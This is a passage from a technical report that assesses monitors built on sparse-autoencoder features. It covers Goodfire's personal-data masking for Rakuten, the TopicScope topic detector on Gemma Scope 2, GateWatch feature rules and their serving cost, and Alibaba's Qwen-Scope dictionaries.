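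*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the advice about known concepts, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Steering is a different task from monitoring, so this doesn't overturn the results on probes, but it does count against a general rule that SAEs do worse whenever the concept is known. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) raises the concern that a concept a probe can read from the activations may not be what drives the model's behaviour. This may not matter for an alarm, which only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, but an auditor who wants to explain why a model misbehaved also needs evidence of the cause.

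Marks had already objected in 2025 that the choice between unknown and known concepts leaves out an important case, in which people know what they want to detect but cannot collect data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. With readable features, someone can find the ones related to gender and remove them without any examples labelled by gender. He thought that most of the value of interpretability lay in cases like this. One participant in the same discussion doubted that they would come up often if people put as much effort into creating data as they now put into interpretability. Privacy rules can create a milder version of the problem by preventing a company from training on its users' messages. Goodfire encountered this at the Japanese company Rakuten, where SAE probes did better than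 the alternatives when trained on synthetic data and tested on real data.

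## Personal-data detection at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, runs AI agents that send some text to outside model providers. Customers type names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses into their messages, and Rakuten wanted to remove this personal data before sending the text. It began working on the problem with Goodfire in 2024. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes the monitor that Rakuten later used.

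The messages are in English and Japanese. The monitor has to find the exact tokens to mask, so detecting that a message contains an address is not enough. Masking a harmless word is a minor error, but a missed address gets sent outside the company, so the developers cared most about recall, the share of the personal data that a method finds.

For privacy reasons, the team could use customers' messages for testing but not for training, Mark Bissell of Goodfire explained in the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). A language model wrote the training examples instead. Real messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of personal data.

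### A sidecar model with its own dictionary

Rakuten runs a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the one that answers customers, and the monitor reads the smaller model's activations as it processes each message. Goodfire calls this second model a sidecar. The setup suits a third-party monitor because the main model can be closed, and Rakuten can replace it without making the feature dictionary out of date. But the sidecar processes only the message, so its activations can't reveal anything about the main model's internal state. The system is in effect a text classifier built on another model's activations, and it has to compete with ordinary text classifiers.

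Goodfire trained the dictionary for this job. It was not one of the two dictionaries the company released in January 2025, and it was not among the six public models listed on Goodfire's Hugging Face page in September 2026.

| | Rakuten dictionary | Released for Llama 3.1 8B | Released for Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
| Layer | 12 | 19 | 50 |
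| Training text | Web pages, some of them Japanese | Chat conversations | Chat conversations |
| Active features per token | Not stated | 91 | 121 |
| Public | No | Yes, after removals | Yes, after removals |

The chat conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and language models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why the company preferred these conversations for an earlier Llama dictionary. Dictionaries trained on web text, or on a model without chat training, had interesting features but worked less well in chat applications. The researchers suspected that many useful features fire on the special tokens that structure a chat, which web pages lack. For Rakuten, Goodfire still used web text and the base model. Detecting a phone number probably depends less on chat structure, and the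 dictionary needed Japanese training text.

The released dictionaries are also incomplete. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its 8B dictionary and 3.5% from its 70B one, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024). These figures include dead features, which never fire, so they overstate how many useful features are missing. But most of the harmful features Goodfire removed concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which someone monitoring for crime might want. On the download page for the 8B dictionary, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, Goodfire invites safety researchers to request the missing features. The page refers readers to Goodfire's hosted interface for the labels, but the company has since deprecated that interface.

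### From a message to masked words

The software splits a message into chunks of up to 128 tokens and runs each through the sidecar. In the tests, neighbouring chunks overlapped by 32 tokens, so that most addresses cut by one boundary would appear whole in the next chunk. The short chunks also limited the size of the activations. Activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, so a probe trained on short texts may misread long ones.

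For each token, the SAE's encoder converts the residual stream at the end of layer 12 into 32,768 feature strengths, and the software then sets most of them to zero. Goodfire chose which ones to keep with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. With $k = 50$, ordinary TopK would keep the 50 largest strengths on every token. BatchTopK would keep the $50 \times 128 = 6{,}400$ largest strengths across a full chunk of 128 tokens, so a complicated token could have 80 active features and a comma only five. Whether a feature is active on a token therefore depends on the rest of the chunk, including words that come later. This would be awkward for a monitor that checks a response while the model writes it, but Rakuten has the whole message before it starts checking.

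A classifier then labels each token as a personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. The team tried three kinds of classifier, and a random forest worked best on SAE features. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is feature 512 above 0.3?", and then votes for a class. Goodfire reports no decision threshold. A five-class classifier does not need one, because it can choose the class with the most votes, but Rakuten could raise recall by masking every token for which, say, a fifth of the trees vote for some kind of personal data.

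The dictionary adds little computation. Its encoder needs $4{,}096 \times 32{,}768$ multiplications per token, about 134 million, while a full pass through the sidecar needs roughly 8 billion. A probe on raw activations needs the sidecar too.

### What the SAE probe beat

Goodfire tested each method on synthetic messages like those in the training set, on a mixture that included synthetic messages made to look more like production traffic, and on real messages from Rakuten. It scored whole items of personal data. An exact match required the method to mark precisely the right tokens, and a partial match required at least half of them, under any of the four personal-data classes. A method that marks six of an address's eight tokens gets a partial match, although the other two still leak. Exact match is therefore closer to what Rakuten needs, but it is too harsh on a method that masks the whole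 address and one extra comma.

| Compared with the SAE probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Tree-based classifiers on raw activations | SAE probe had higher recall and lost much less on real messages |
| Attention probes, one on raw activations and one on SAE features | SAE probe had higher recall, by a smaller margin on real messages |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same task | Equal on exact matches, SAE probe worse on partial matches |
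| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to find personal data | F1 of 96% for the SAE probe, 51% for the prompted model |
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | Comparable F1, SAE probe about 10 times cheaper |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Comparable F1, SAE probe about 500 times cheaper |

Goodfire charts the recall results but does not state the size of the gap in its text. The most important result for a buyer is probably DeBERTa's. This model was trained on the same synthetic examples and used no dictionary. It was considerably smaller than the sidecar and did at least as well on both measures. It should also be cheaper to run, although the published cost comparison covers only prompted models.

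Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning a small model is sometimes the better choice. It argues that the sidecar lets a company add probes later with almost no extra overhead and without affecting existing ones. Adding a task to a fine-tuned classifier means either retraining it, which may harm its performance on the old task, or running a second one. For a company with dozens of rules to enforce, this difference could matter more than a small gap in recall. Raw-activation probes have the same advantage over fine-tuning. A dictionary adds features that people can read to check what a probe relies on, though Goodfire says only that its first look at them was encouraging.

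The gap between 96% and 51% is less impressive than it looks because the SAE probe was trained on labelled examples, whereas the prompted model was used off the shelf with only instructions. Goodfire describes the prompted model as exactly the same model as the sidecar. If that means the base version, it had not been trained to follow instructions well. As Goodfire concludes, the comparison shows that a small model's activations can contain information that a prompt fails to bring out, but a probe on raw activations would show this too.

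It is also unclear which test set the 96% comes from, so nobody should read it as a result on real customers' messages. Nor does it settle how much personal data slips through, because F1 depends on precision as well as recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An F1 of 96% could mean perfect precision with about 92% recall, or perfect recall with about 92% precision. The monitor might therefore miss anywhere from almost none to about one in 13 of the items it should detect.

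The cost savings come from using a small model, so they apply to any probe on the sidecar. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for potential customers, gives the savings as 15 to 500 times instead of 10 to 500. Both prompted models date from 2025, and the ratio will have changed with newer models and prices.

Two further experiments compared SAE features with raw activations. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the two languages mixed, but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a different dictionary, trained on the instruction-tuned model, so this is not a clean comparison between languages. The team also corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training data by giving personal-data tokens the wrong class, such as labelling a phone number as an address. SAE probes generally held up better, even in English,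 whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such advantage with flipped labels. These errors were fairly mild for Rakuten's purpose, because a system that masks all four classes would still mask a phone number it mistook for an address. The team did not test the more dangerous error of marking personal data as harmless in the training set.

### Why features might carry over to real messages

The result surprised Goodfire itself. Earlier work had mostly favoured raw activations, including the harmful-intent test by Smith and colleagues, in which SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Goodfire offers four possible reasons for the difference:

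- The step from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- The Rakuten dictionary had eight features for each entry of the activation, while earlier ones mostly had 32.
- The monitor had to classify single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The mechanism offered for the second reason is that a large dictionary tends to split a broad concept like "phone number" into narrow ones, such as "phone number in a contact form" and "phone number after a greeting". If phone numbers in the synthetic messages appear only after greetings, the classifier learns to use that one feature and misses the numbers in contact forms. A smaller dictionary is more likely to have a single feature for both. This is plausible, but in December 2024 Goodfire expected the opposite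 and wrote that classification would probably benefit from broader dictionaries. The Japanese test does not help settle the question, because its dictionary had 32 features per entry and still beat raw activations, but only on data like its training set.

A more general explanation is that the dictionary had already learned from varied real text. Synthetic messages written by one language model resemble each other, and a classifier on raw activations can pick up any pattern they share. Features learned from web pages can't encode the patterns of a synthetic dataset that the SAE wasn't trained on. The classifier can still rely on the wrong features. If every synthetic phone number follows "you can reach me at", a feature for that phrase will seem as useful as one for phone numbers. Marks raised a similar objection to the DeepMind test, that even a perfect dictionary need not make a classifier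 generalise.

The choice of classifier may also explain some of the advantage. Each question in a decision tree tests only one number. This suits SAE features, because each is already a weighted sum of the whole activation. It works less well on raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many entries. Suppose a toy activation has two entries, and the model represents phone numbers by the direction $(1, 1)$ and tables by the direction $(1, -1)$. An SAE feature for phone numbers then has the encoder row $(0.5, 0.5)$.

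| Token | Raw activation | Phone-number feature |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number in a sentence | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| Ordinary word in a sentence | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Phone number in a table | $(2, 0)$ | 1 |
| Ordinary word in a table | $(1, -1)$ | 0 |

If the synthetic messages contain no tables, a tree on the raw activation is trained on only the first two rows. It can separate them by splitting on whether the second entry is above 0.5, but it will then miss every phone number in a real table. If it splits on the first entry instead, it will mask ordinary words in tables. A tree that splits on whether the phone-number feature is above 0.5 classifies all four rows correctly, but so does a linear probe on the raw activation with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, which needs no dictionary.

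Goodfire tried logistic regression, a linear method, but found that XGBoost, another tree-based method, worked best on raw activations. It does not say which data it used for this comparison. If it used the synthetic data, a linear probe might still have worked better on real messages. The attention probes, which rely on weighted sums of the activation, provide some evidence on this. Their performance dropped less on real messages than that of the tree-based classifiers on raw activations, but they still did worse than the SAE probe. The attention probe that used SAE features also did worse than the random forest, so the features alone did not produce the best result. Goodfire thinks attention probes may have struggled because the task differed so much from earlier ones.

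Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, gave a simpler explanation in the February 2026 Latent Space interview, saying that SAEs did well at Rakuten largely because the data was noisier. She said the company had often seen raw-activation probes beat SAE probes at detecting things like hallucinations and harmful intent, and that SAE probes had no such advantage where it had good datasets. If she is right, a customer with clean labels should not expect Rakuten's result.

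Testing whether the dictionary itself is responsible would require running the same classifiers, including linear ones, on both raw activations and SAE features, choosing between them using only synthetic data, and scoring them once on real messages. A useful control would be an encoder of the same size with random rows. If random features worked equally well on real messages, the benefit would come from giving the trees more weighted sums to choose from, not from the concepts the SAE had learned. Training dictionaries of several sizes on the same text would test Goodfire's explanation about splitting.

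No independent group seems to have published a replication by October 2026. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a system for running language models together with interpretability tools, cites the deployment as an industry report. The figures therefore come only from Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, and its customer Rakuten. Goodfire did publish several findings that don't help its sales, such as the DeBERTa result, and Rakuten chose to deploy the monitor, which according to Deng checks all user queries every day. An outsider still can't tell from either fact how large the advantage was.

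An exact replication would need Rakuten's messages, which have to stay private, and a dictionary that Goodfire has not released. A researcher could approximate it with *Llama Scope*, which includes dictionaries for every layer of the same base model, some with about 32,000 features. The researcher could train probes at layer 12 on synthetic messages and test them on any collection of real text with marked personal data, but would first have to check how well those dictionaries handle Japanese, the language in which Goodfire's SAE probes had their clearest advantage over raw activations on the training distribution.

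## A topic monitor built on Gemma Scope 2

Goodfire trained Rakuten's dictionary for the job, but most outsiders will have to use a dictionary as its maker published it. Mallagundla and Patel of Mercity used Gemma Scope 2, Google's set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, this way. Their monitor, TopicScope, assigns a topic to each token of a response while the model is still writing it. They trained only a small classifier and left the model and dictionaries unchanged.

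### What Google published for Gemma 3

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders with and without the linear skip term. Google also made a version of each dictionary for the instruction-tuned model by training the base version further on chats. Few outsiders could afford to produce a release like this. McDougall and colleagues wrote in the announcement that it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total.

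The choice is widest at four layers of each model, which lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through.

| | Every layer | Four selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 16,000 or 256,000 | 16,000 to 256,000, and 1 million for the residual stream |
| Target number of active features per token | 10 or 100 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Features per transcoder | 16,000 or 256,000 | 16,000 to 256,000 |
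| Dictionaries that span layers | Cross-layer transcoders, for the 270M and 1B models only | Crosscoders with 64,000 to 1 million features |

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers together, so a concept that persists across layers can have one feature instead of several near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder does something similar for the MLPs of a whole model. Both are mainly for researchers who want to trace how a model reached an answer. TopicScope uses only the ordinary residual-stream SAEs.

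Google also switched to the Matryoshka design for training the SAEs, which Smith and colleagues had credited with reducing absorption. This design trains the features at the start of the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, so a broad feature is less likely to lose cases to a more specific one. Google also added a penalty for features that fire too often. Under the strictest version, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. This should help a monitor, because a feature that fires on a large share of all tokens is poorly suited to flagging a particular topic.

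The announcement includes a picture of a feature for "online scams and fraudulent emails", which our bank might want to use. The highlighted phrases include "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding", but also "discounted" and "spot a scam". A monitor built on this feature alone would probably raise an alert when the bank's assistant warned a customer about a scam.

### How Google measured quality

A dictionary with more active features per token can reconstruct activations better, but its output is harder to read. McDougall and colleagues therefore compared reconstruction quality at different levels of sparsity. One of their measures is the fraction of variance unexplained,

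$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0.2 means that the dictionary's squared error is a fifth of the error from guessing the average every time.

FVU weights every part of the activation equally. To test whether the missing part matters to the model, the researchers replaced $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model was running and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Residual-stream SAEs worsened predictions more than the others, although their FVU was similar. This may be because later layers receive everything through the residual stream, whereas an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it. Most monitors read the residual stream, so reconstruction error there should concern a buyer most.

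The team tested whether people could understand the features by scoring machine-written labels, much as Cunningham and colleagues had. The difference was that the language model was given a shuffled list of passages and had to pick out the ones on which a feature fired. Features that rarely fired scored slightly better. Wider dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on these scores.

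McDougall and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Their tests mostly used text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, and none measured how well a classifier works when it uses the features as input. A company choosing between these dictionaries therefore has to test them on its own task.

### The topic-labelling task

A phone company's billing assistant should discuss invoices and refunds but not give legal advice. Most existing tools for keeping an assistant on topic classify the user's prompt or the finished response. Monitors that run during generation usually detect harmful content and use only two or three classes. Mallagundla and Patel wanted a monitor that could distinguish many topics and detect a change of topic partway through a response.

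GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations, each with a short prompt and a long response. The same model then checked each conversation against its instructions. The conversations cover seven topics: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources and healthcare. Each conversation covers 2.65 topics on average. In one example, the user asks for climate and technology news, help with a duplicate charge, and an internal memo about the lessons learned.

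GPT-5.6 Luna also marked where each topic began and ended, which gave 8.2 million labelled response tokens. To stop the monitor from relying on phrases such as "on a separate note", the researchers used an obvious connective for 40% of the multi-topic conversations, a weaker one for 35% and none for 25%. They trained on 7,000 conversations, used 1,500 to choose between versions of each classifier, and kept 1,500 for testing.

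The 1B and 4B Gemma models then each processed these conversations separately, and the SAEs encoded each model's activations at its last ten layers. Training on text that Gemma processed but did not generate is possible for the same reason that replay works.

The classifier, which the researchers call a detector, sees only the current and earlier tokens. They tried three kinds:

- A GRU keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token.
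- A ConvNeXt-style network looks at a window of recent tokens.
- A Transformer can look back at every earlier token.

The ConvNeXt detector has six stacked layers, each of which combines seven positions. The spacing between those positions doubles with each layer, so the detector's window covers $1 + 6 \cdot (1+2+4+8+16+32) = 379$ tokens. The written responses average about 820 tokens, so the prompt is outside the window by the second half of a typical response.

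### Choosing 150 features per layer

Each SAE has 16,384 features, or 163,840 across ten layers. Mallagundla and Patel kept 150 features per layer and compared four ways of choosing them.

The simplest rule, summation, adds up each feature's strength over the training text and keeps the features with the largest totals. It needs no labels, but it favours features that are strong everywhere. The F-statistic rule compares how much a feature's average differs between topics with how much its strength varies within each topic:

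$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(m_c - m)^2 / (C-1)}{\sum_c \sum_{t \in c} (f_t - m_c)^2 / (N-C)}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the feature's strength on token $t$, $m_c$ is its average over the $n_c$ tokens of topic $c$, and $m$ is its average over all $N$ tokens. $C$ is the number of topics. A toy case with two topics and four tokens shows how far the two rules can disagree:

| | Legal tokens | Healthcare tokens | Sum | $F$ |
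|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 9, 11 | 9, 11 | 40 | 0 |
| Feature B | 3, 5 | 0, 0 | 8 | 16 |

Summation would keep feature A, which is useless for telling the topics apart, and the F-statistic would keep feature B.

The F-statistic scores each feature separately, so several of the top-scoring features may carry the same information. Group lasso, the third rule, fits a linear probe to all the features at once, with a penalty that pushes most features' weights to zero, so it can drop a feature that duplicates another. Detectors using these two rules scored within 0.4 points of each other, and the F-statistic is the better choice because it takes a single pass through the data and has no settings to tune.

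Dynamic selection keeps the 150 strongest features on each token, so the list changes from token to token. Each feature still needs its own entry in the detector's input, which therefore has about 54,000 entries instead of 1,500.

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) select features with a rule that ignores how strongly they fire. For a monitor with two classes, they take the share of examples in each class on which a feature fires and keep the features with the largest difference. A feature that fires in 60% of spam messages and 10% of ordinary ones scores 0.5. The rule suits their monitor, which uses only whether a feature fired. But they warn that ranking features one at a time can miss useful combinations, and that keeping too few can make different examples look identical. With eight features, 95% of examples in a task about sad tweets had the same firing pattern as at least one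 example with the opposite label. With 128 features, 0.2% did.

On Google's download page for the 4B model, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000 features with 30 to 60 active per token. Mallagundla and Patel instead used about 16,000 features and the sparsest setting, which the page describes as 10 to 20 active. Google offers the 30-to-60 setting only at the four selected layers, so it was not available at most of the ten layers they wanted, but a 256,000-feature dictionary was.

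The reported figure of about 1,380 non-zero values per token under dynamic selection, or 138 per layer, is also hard to reconcile with that setting. An SAE with 10 to 20 active features should leave most of the 150 places empty. Perhaps far more features are active on this text than Google intended, or the software ranked the features before applying their thresholds. Anyone who reuses the dictionaries should first count the active features on their own data.

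### Results on written text

Mallagundla and Patel scored the detectors by macro-F1, which is the F1 score for each topic averaged over the seven. On the 1B model, every combination of features and detector scored between 94.0 and 97.3. The results for the 4B model varied more:

| Input to the detector | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
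| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Dynamic | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw activations, no SAE | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

Selecting features by summation lowered the GRU's score to 87.4, and selecting the same number by F-statistic raised it to 96.4. The dictionary therefore contained the necessary features, but summation had selected the wrong ones. An outsider who selects features without labels may blame the dictionary for poor results caused by the selection method.

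The choice of features also affected how evenly a detector used the ten layers. When the researchers set all the features from one layer to zero, the 4B GRU with features chosen by summation lost up to 32.5 points of overlap, a stricter score than F1. With features chosen by the F-statistic, it lost at most 1.2 points. A disturbance to the activations at a single layer could therefore harm the summation detector's performance much more.

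Enterprise documents and human resources were the hardest topics to identify for nearly every detector on the 4B model. A memo about staffing policy could reasonably belong to either, so some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about labels. A difference of half a point between two detectors may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each detector with only one random seed.

### Labelling text that Gemma writes

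In use, the monitor has to label Gemma's own writing. Mallagundla and Patel gave Gemma 1,000 of the test prompts and ran the same detectors, without retraining, on its answers. These answers had no token-level labels, so the researchers compared the predicted topics with the topics in the prompt. Purity is the share of tokens labelled with a requested topic. A response has full coverage if each requested topic receives at least a tenth of the tokens.

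With dynamic selection or either of the label-based rules, purity was 90–98% at both model sizes. Summation again did badly on the 4B model, where the GRU's purity was 69%. Picking among the seven topics at random would give a purity of about 38% on these prompts. Choosing features by the F-statistic raised the GRU's purity to 95% and the ConvNeXt detector's full coverage from 34% to 81%.

Full coverage was lower on Gemma's answers than on the written responses, where the summation detectors had scored 95–99%. It fell from near 100% for prompts with one topic to 34–62% for prompts with four. Mallagundla and Patel think this was mostly because a small model asked about four topics often answers only some of them. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by having people read a sample of the answers.

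A bad monitor can also get a perfect score on both measures. Suppose a response spends its first half on legal matters and its second half on finance. A detector that labels the first half financial and the second half legal gets every token wrong, but has 100% purity and full coverage. Such an extreme failure is unlikely given the macro-F1 scores on written text, but those scores do not measure how accurately the monitor finds the point where Gemma changes topic, which an operator would need to know to stop a response there.

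The test therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that detectors trained on one model's writing still give sensible topics on another's. The prompts were also synthetic, and each conversation had only one turn, although Mallagundla and Patel built TopicScope because assistants drift off topic during long conversations. They tested only 1B and 4B models in their preprint, so TopicScope's performance on the larger models that companies might deploy is unknown.

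### Edited responses and off-topic text

A detector might score well by learning patterns specific to the synthetic data instead of the topics. To check for this, the researchers edited the written responses and compared each detector's scores before and after. They inserted jokes or small talk between topics, removed a requested topic, or changed the order of the topics. As a control, they replaced a passage with another on the same topic.

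The largest drop in macro-F1 was 5 points, for the Transformer when the order changed. In the training data, the response always follows the order of the prompt, and the Transformer can see the whole prompt, so it had apparently learned to use that order. The ConvNeXt detector, which can see only the last 379 tokens, never lost more than 1.1 points. The control made no difference.

When the researchers removed a topic from the response but left it in the prompt, the detectors assigned it to 1–4% of the tokens on average, and to 7–8% for enterprise documents. The ConvNeXt detector made this error least often, but when it did, its confidence was 90–100%.

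The inserted jokes exposed a more serious problem. TopicScope has no class for "none of these", so it has to assign every token to one of the seven topics. It computes a score $s_i$ for each topic and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If a joke gets a score of 5 for general news and 0 for every other topic, the monitor labels it general news with 96% confidence. Errors like this lowered the precision of the general news label from 84% to 61% for one GRU on the 1B model.

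Mallagundla and Patel tested whether low confidence could be used to detect off-topic text. They measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With group lasso features, all the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.92. The ConvNeXt detectors with dynamic features scored only 0.54 and 0.51, although they had some of the highest macro-F1 scores. An operator who chose a monitor by macro-F1 alone could therefore end up with one of the worst at detecting off-topic text.

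TopicScope could catch legal advice from the billing assistant because legal advice is one of its topics, but it might label a poem as general news with high confidence. The researchers suggest adding an off-topic class, which would probably help with jokes and small talk. The operator would still need examples varied enough to represent everything else an assistant might say.

### The same monitor without a dictionary

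To find out what the SAEs contributed, Mallagundla and Patel trained the same detectors on the raw activations of the ten layers. The raw-activation detectors did about as well. In the table above, raw activations gave the best result for ConvNeXt on the 4B model, and F-statistic features were 0.1 points ahead for the other two detectors. On Gemma's own answers, the raw-activation detectors had the highest full coverage on the 4B model, but the Transformer's purity was 88% with raw activations and 96% with F-statistic features.

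The features were about as accurate as raw activations but not clearly more accurate, which fits the advice of Peng and colleagues about known concepts.

The preprint does not compare TopicScope with a classifier that reads the text. This is a large omission for topic monitoring, because a response's topic is usually clear from its words and a small text classifier could also label tokens as they appear. The preprint shows that a published dictionary can support a working monitor, but not that a company should choose such a monitor over a text classifier to track topics.

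The remaining argument for the SAEs is that they allow a smaller detector. On the 4B model, a detector using static features (any of the three rules with a fixed list) has 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for a detector on raw activations. The static detectors are the same size on both Gemma models because their input always has about 1,500 entries, while the raw input has 11,520 entries on the 1B model and 25,600 on the 4B model.

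But these figures leave out the encoder rows of the chosen features, which also have to run. Each row has as many weights as the activation has entries. On the 4B model, that makes

$$150 \times 10 \times 2{,}560 = 3{,}840{,}000$$

weights. The ten complete SAEs have 839 million parameters, about half of them in the decoders, which a monitor never uses. Adding the encoder rows to the detectors gives a fairer comparison, in millions of parameters:

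| Detector | Detector on features | Encoder rows | Total | Detector on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.1 | 3.84 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 3.84 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| Transformer | 1.4 | 3.84 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

The feature monitor is still smaller, but only by about a quarter to a third for two of the three detectors. The total also grows with the model. Each extra entry in the activation adds 1,500 encoder weights to the feature monitor and 2,560 weights to a ConvNeXt or Transformer detector on raw activations.

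A raw-activation detector could probably be made smaller too. Removing the most important layer from the 4B ConvNeXt detector on raw activations reduced overlap by only 0.4 points, which suggests the layers contain much of the same information. A version that read five layers would need half the input weights. Another useful test would be to replace the SAE's encoder rows with the same number of rows trained for the task. If those worked as well, the saving would come from compressing the activations, which does not require a published dictionary.

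A person can also look up the features' labels, but the labels do not explain how the detector combines 1,500 features over hundreds of tokens. Mallagundla and Patel found that a few features mattered much more than others. Removing the ten most influential features from a detector's most important layer reduced overlap by up to 10.3 points, while removing the ten least influential reduced it by at most 0.16. They do not describe anyone using the labels to find or correct an error.

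### The cost of running many monitors

A single monitor adds little computation, whether it runs only the chosen encoder rows or all ten encoders in full. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so the 4B model performs about 4 billion. The 1,500 chosen encoder rows add 3.84 million, or about 0.1%. Running all ten encoders in full would add about 419 million, or 10%. Dynamic selection requires the full encoders, as a TopK dictionary would. The extra computation is hard to justify on the 4B model because the best detector with dynamic features scored slightly below the same detector on raw activations.

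The cost matters more to a host that runs hundreds of monitors for different customers and rules. Spanioli and David, at the Technion in Israel, measured it on Gemma 2 9B with the first Gemma Scope. Their monitors are short logical rules about whether features fire, and each rule uses 3.8 features on average. One rule sends a support ticket to human resources if either of two features fires.

These rules were 80.5% accurate across 24 tasks from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. A probe on a full dictionary of 16,000 features scored 81.7%, and the best method on raw activations scored 83.8%. The rules could use all 42 layers and every token, while the other methods used only the last token at layer 20. When restricted to that same token and layer, the rules scored 7.6 points below the dictionary probe. The rules also did worse on tasks that depend on how sentences relate to each other,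 such as judging whether one answers another, than on tasks like spotting spam.

A rule takes about 26 KiB of memory, compared with 115,261 KiB for a probe that loads the full encoder. Spanioli and David describe this as a 4,380-fold saving, but most of it comes from not loading unused features. They estimate that the dictionary probe would need only about 1,800 KiB if it kept just the rows it uses. They give 113 KiB for logistic regression on raw activations, which seems high because its 3,584 weights would take only 7 KiB in the 16-bit format they use for encoder rows. A linear probe stored in that format should be smaller than a rule, because it has one row of weights and a rule with 3.8 features has nearly four.

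Features save computation when many monitors share them. If 50 rules use the same feature for legal terms, the host computes it once. Spanioli and David tested this by running 1,000 monitors at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on one A100 chip. Each monitor could read every layer and token.

| Type of monitor | Share of normal throughput kept |
|---|---|
| Logical rules on selected features | 97–98% |
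| Linear probes on raw activations | 95–96% |
| Probes on full SAEs, and small neural networks on raw activations | 66–81% |

The slowest monitors also used memory the server needs for conversations in progress, leaving 68–72% of it free, whereas the rules left at least 99.8%. In a separate test with live requests, the rules increased the delay on the slowest 1% of generation steps by 5.5%, while full-SAE probes nearly doubled it. Many of the 1,000 monitors had random weights or made-up rules because the test measured only speed and memory.

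The linear probes were nearly as fast as the rules because Spanioli and David ran both the same way, processing each layer's activations as the model produced them instead of storing them all for later. The probes needed about ten times as much memory for weights as the rules did, but most of the speed did not depend on a dictionary.

The benefit of the rules is that a person can read each decision in full, but this helps only if the feature labels make sense. One rule judged whether sentences were grammatical with 80% accuracy. According to their labels, two of its features respond to financial results and legal terms. A reader of that rule would know exactly which features led to a decision, but not what those features had to do with grammar.

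## Toxicity detection with Qwen-Scope

Mallagundla and Patel tested Google's dictionaries as outsiders, whereas Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Qwen models, tested its own. Alibaba released its SAEs as Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026, according to the blog AI Beat (2026). In the accompanying report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues describe an unusually simple toxicity classifier that flags a text if any of a few chosen features fires anywhere in it.

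### What Alibaba released

Qwen-Scope covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. All of its SAEs use TopK and read the residual stream.

| Model | Version | Layers | Features per SAE | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Base | 28 | 32,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 36 | 64,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Base | 24 | 32,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Base | 32 | 64,000 | 50 or 100 |
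| Qwen3.5-27B | Instruction-tuned | 64 | 80,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base | 48 | 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 (narrow) or 100 (wide) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base | 40 | 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 (narrow) or 100 (wide) |

Each model has two sets of SAEs, for 14 sets in all, and each set covers every layer. The last two rows list mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative MLP blocks and use only a few of them on each token. For these two models, the wider dictionary also allows more active features, so a user who finds that it works better can't tell whether the width or the number of active features is responsible.

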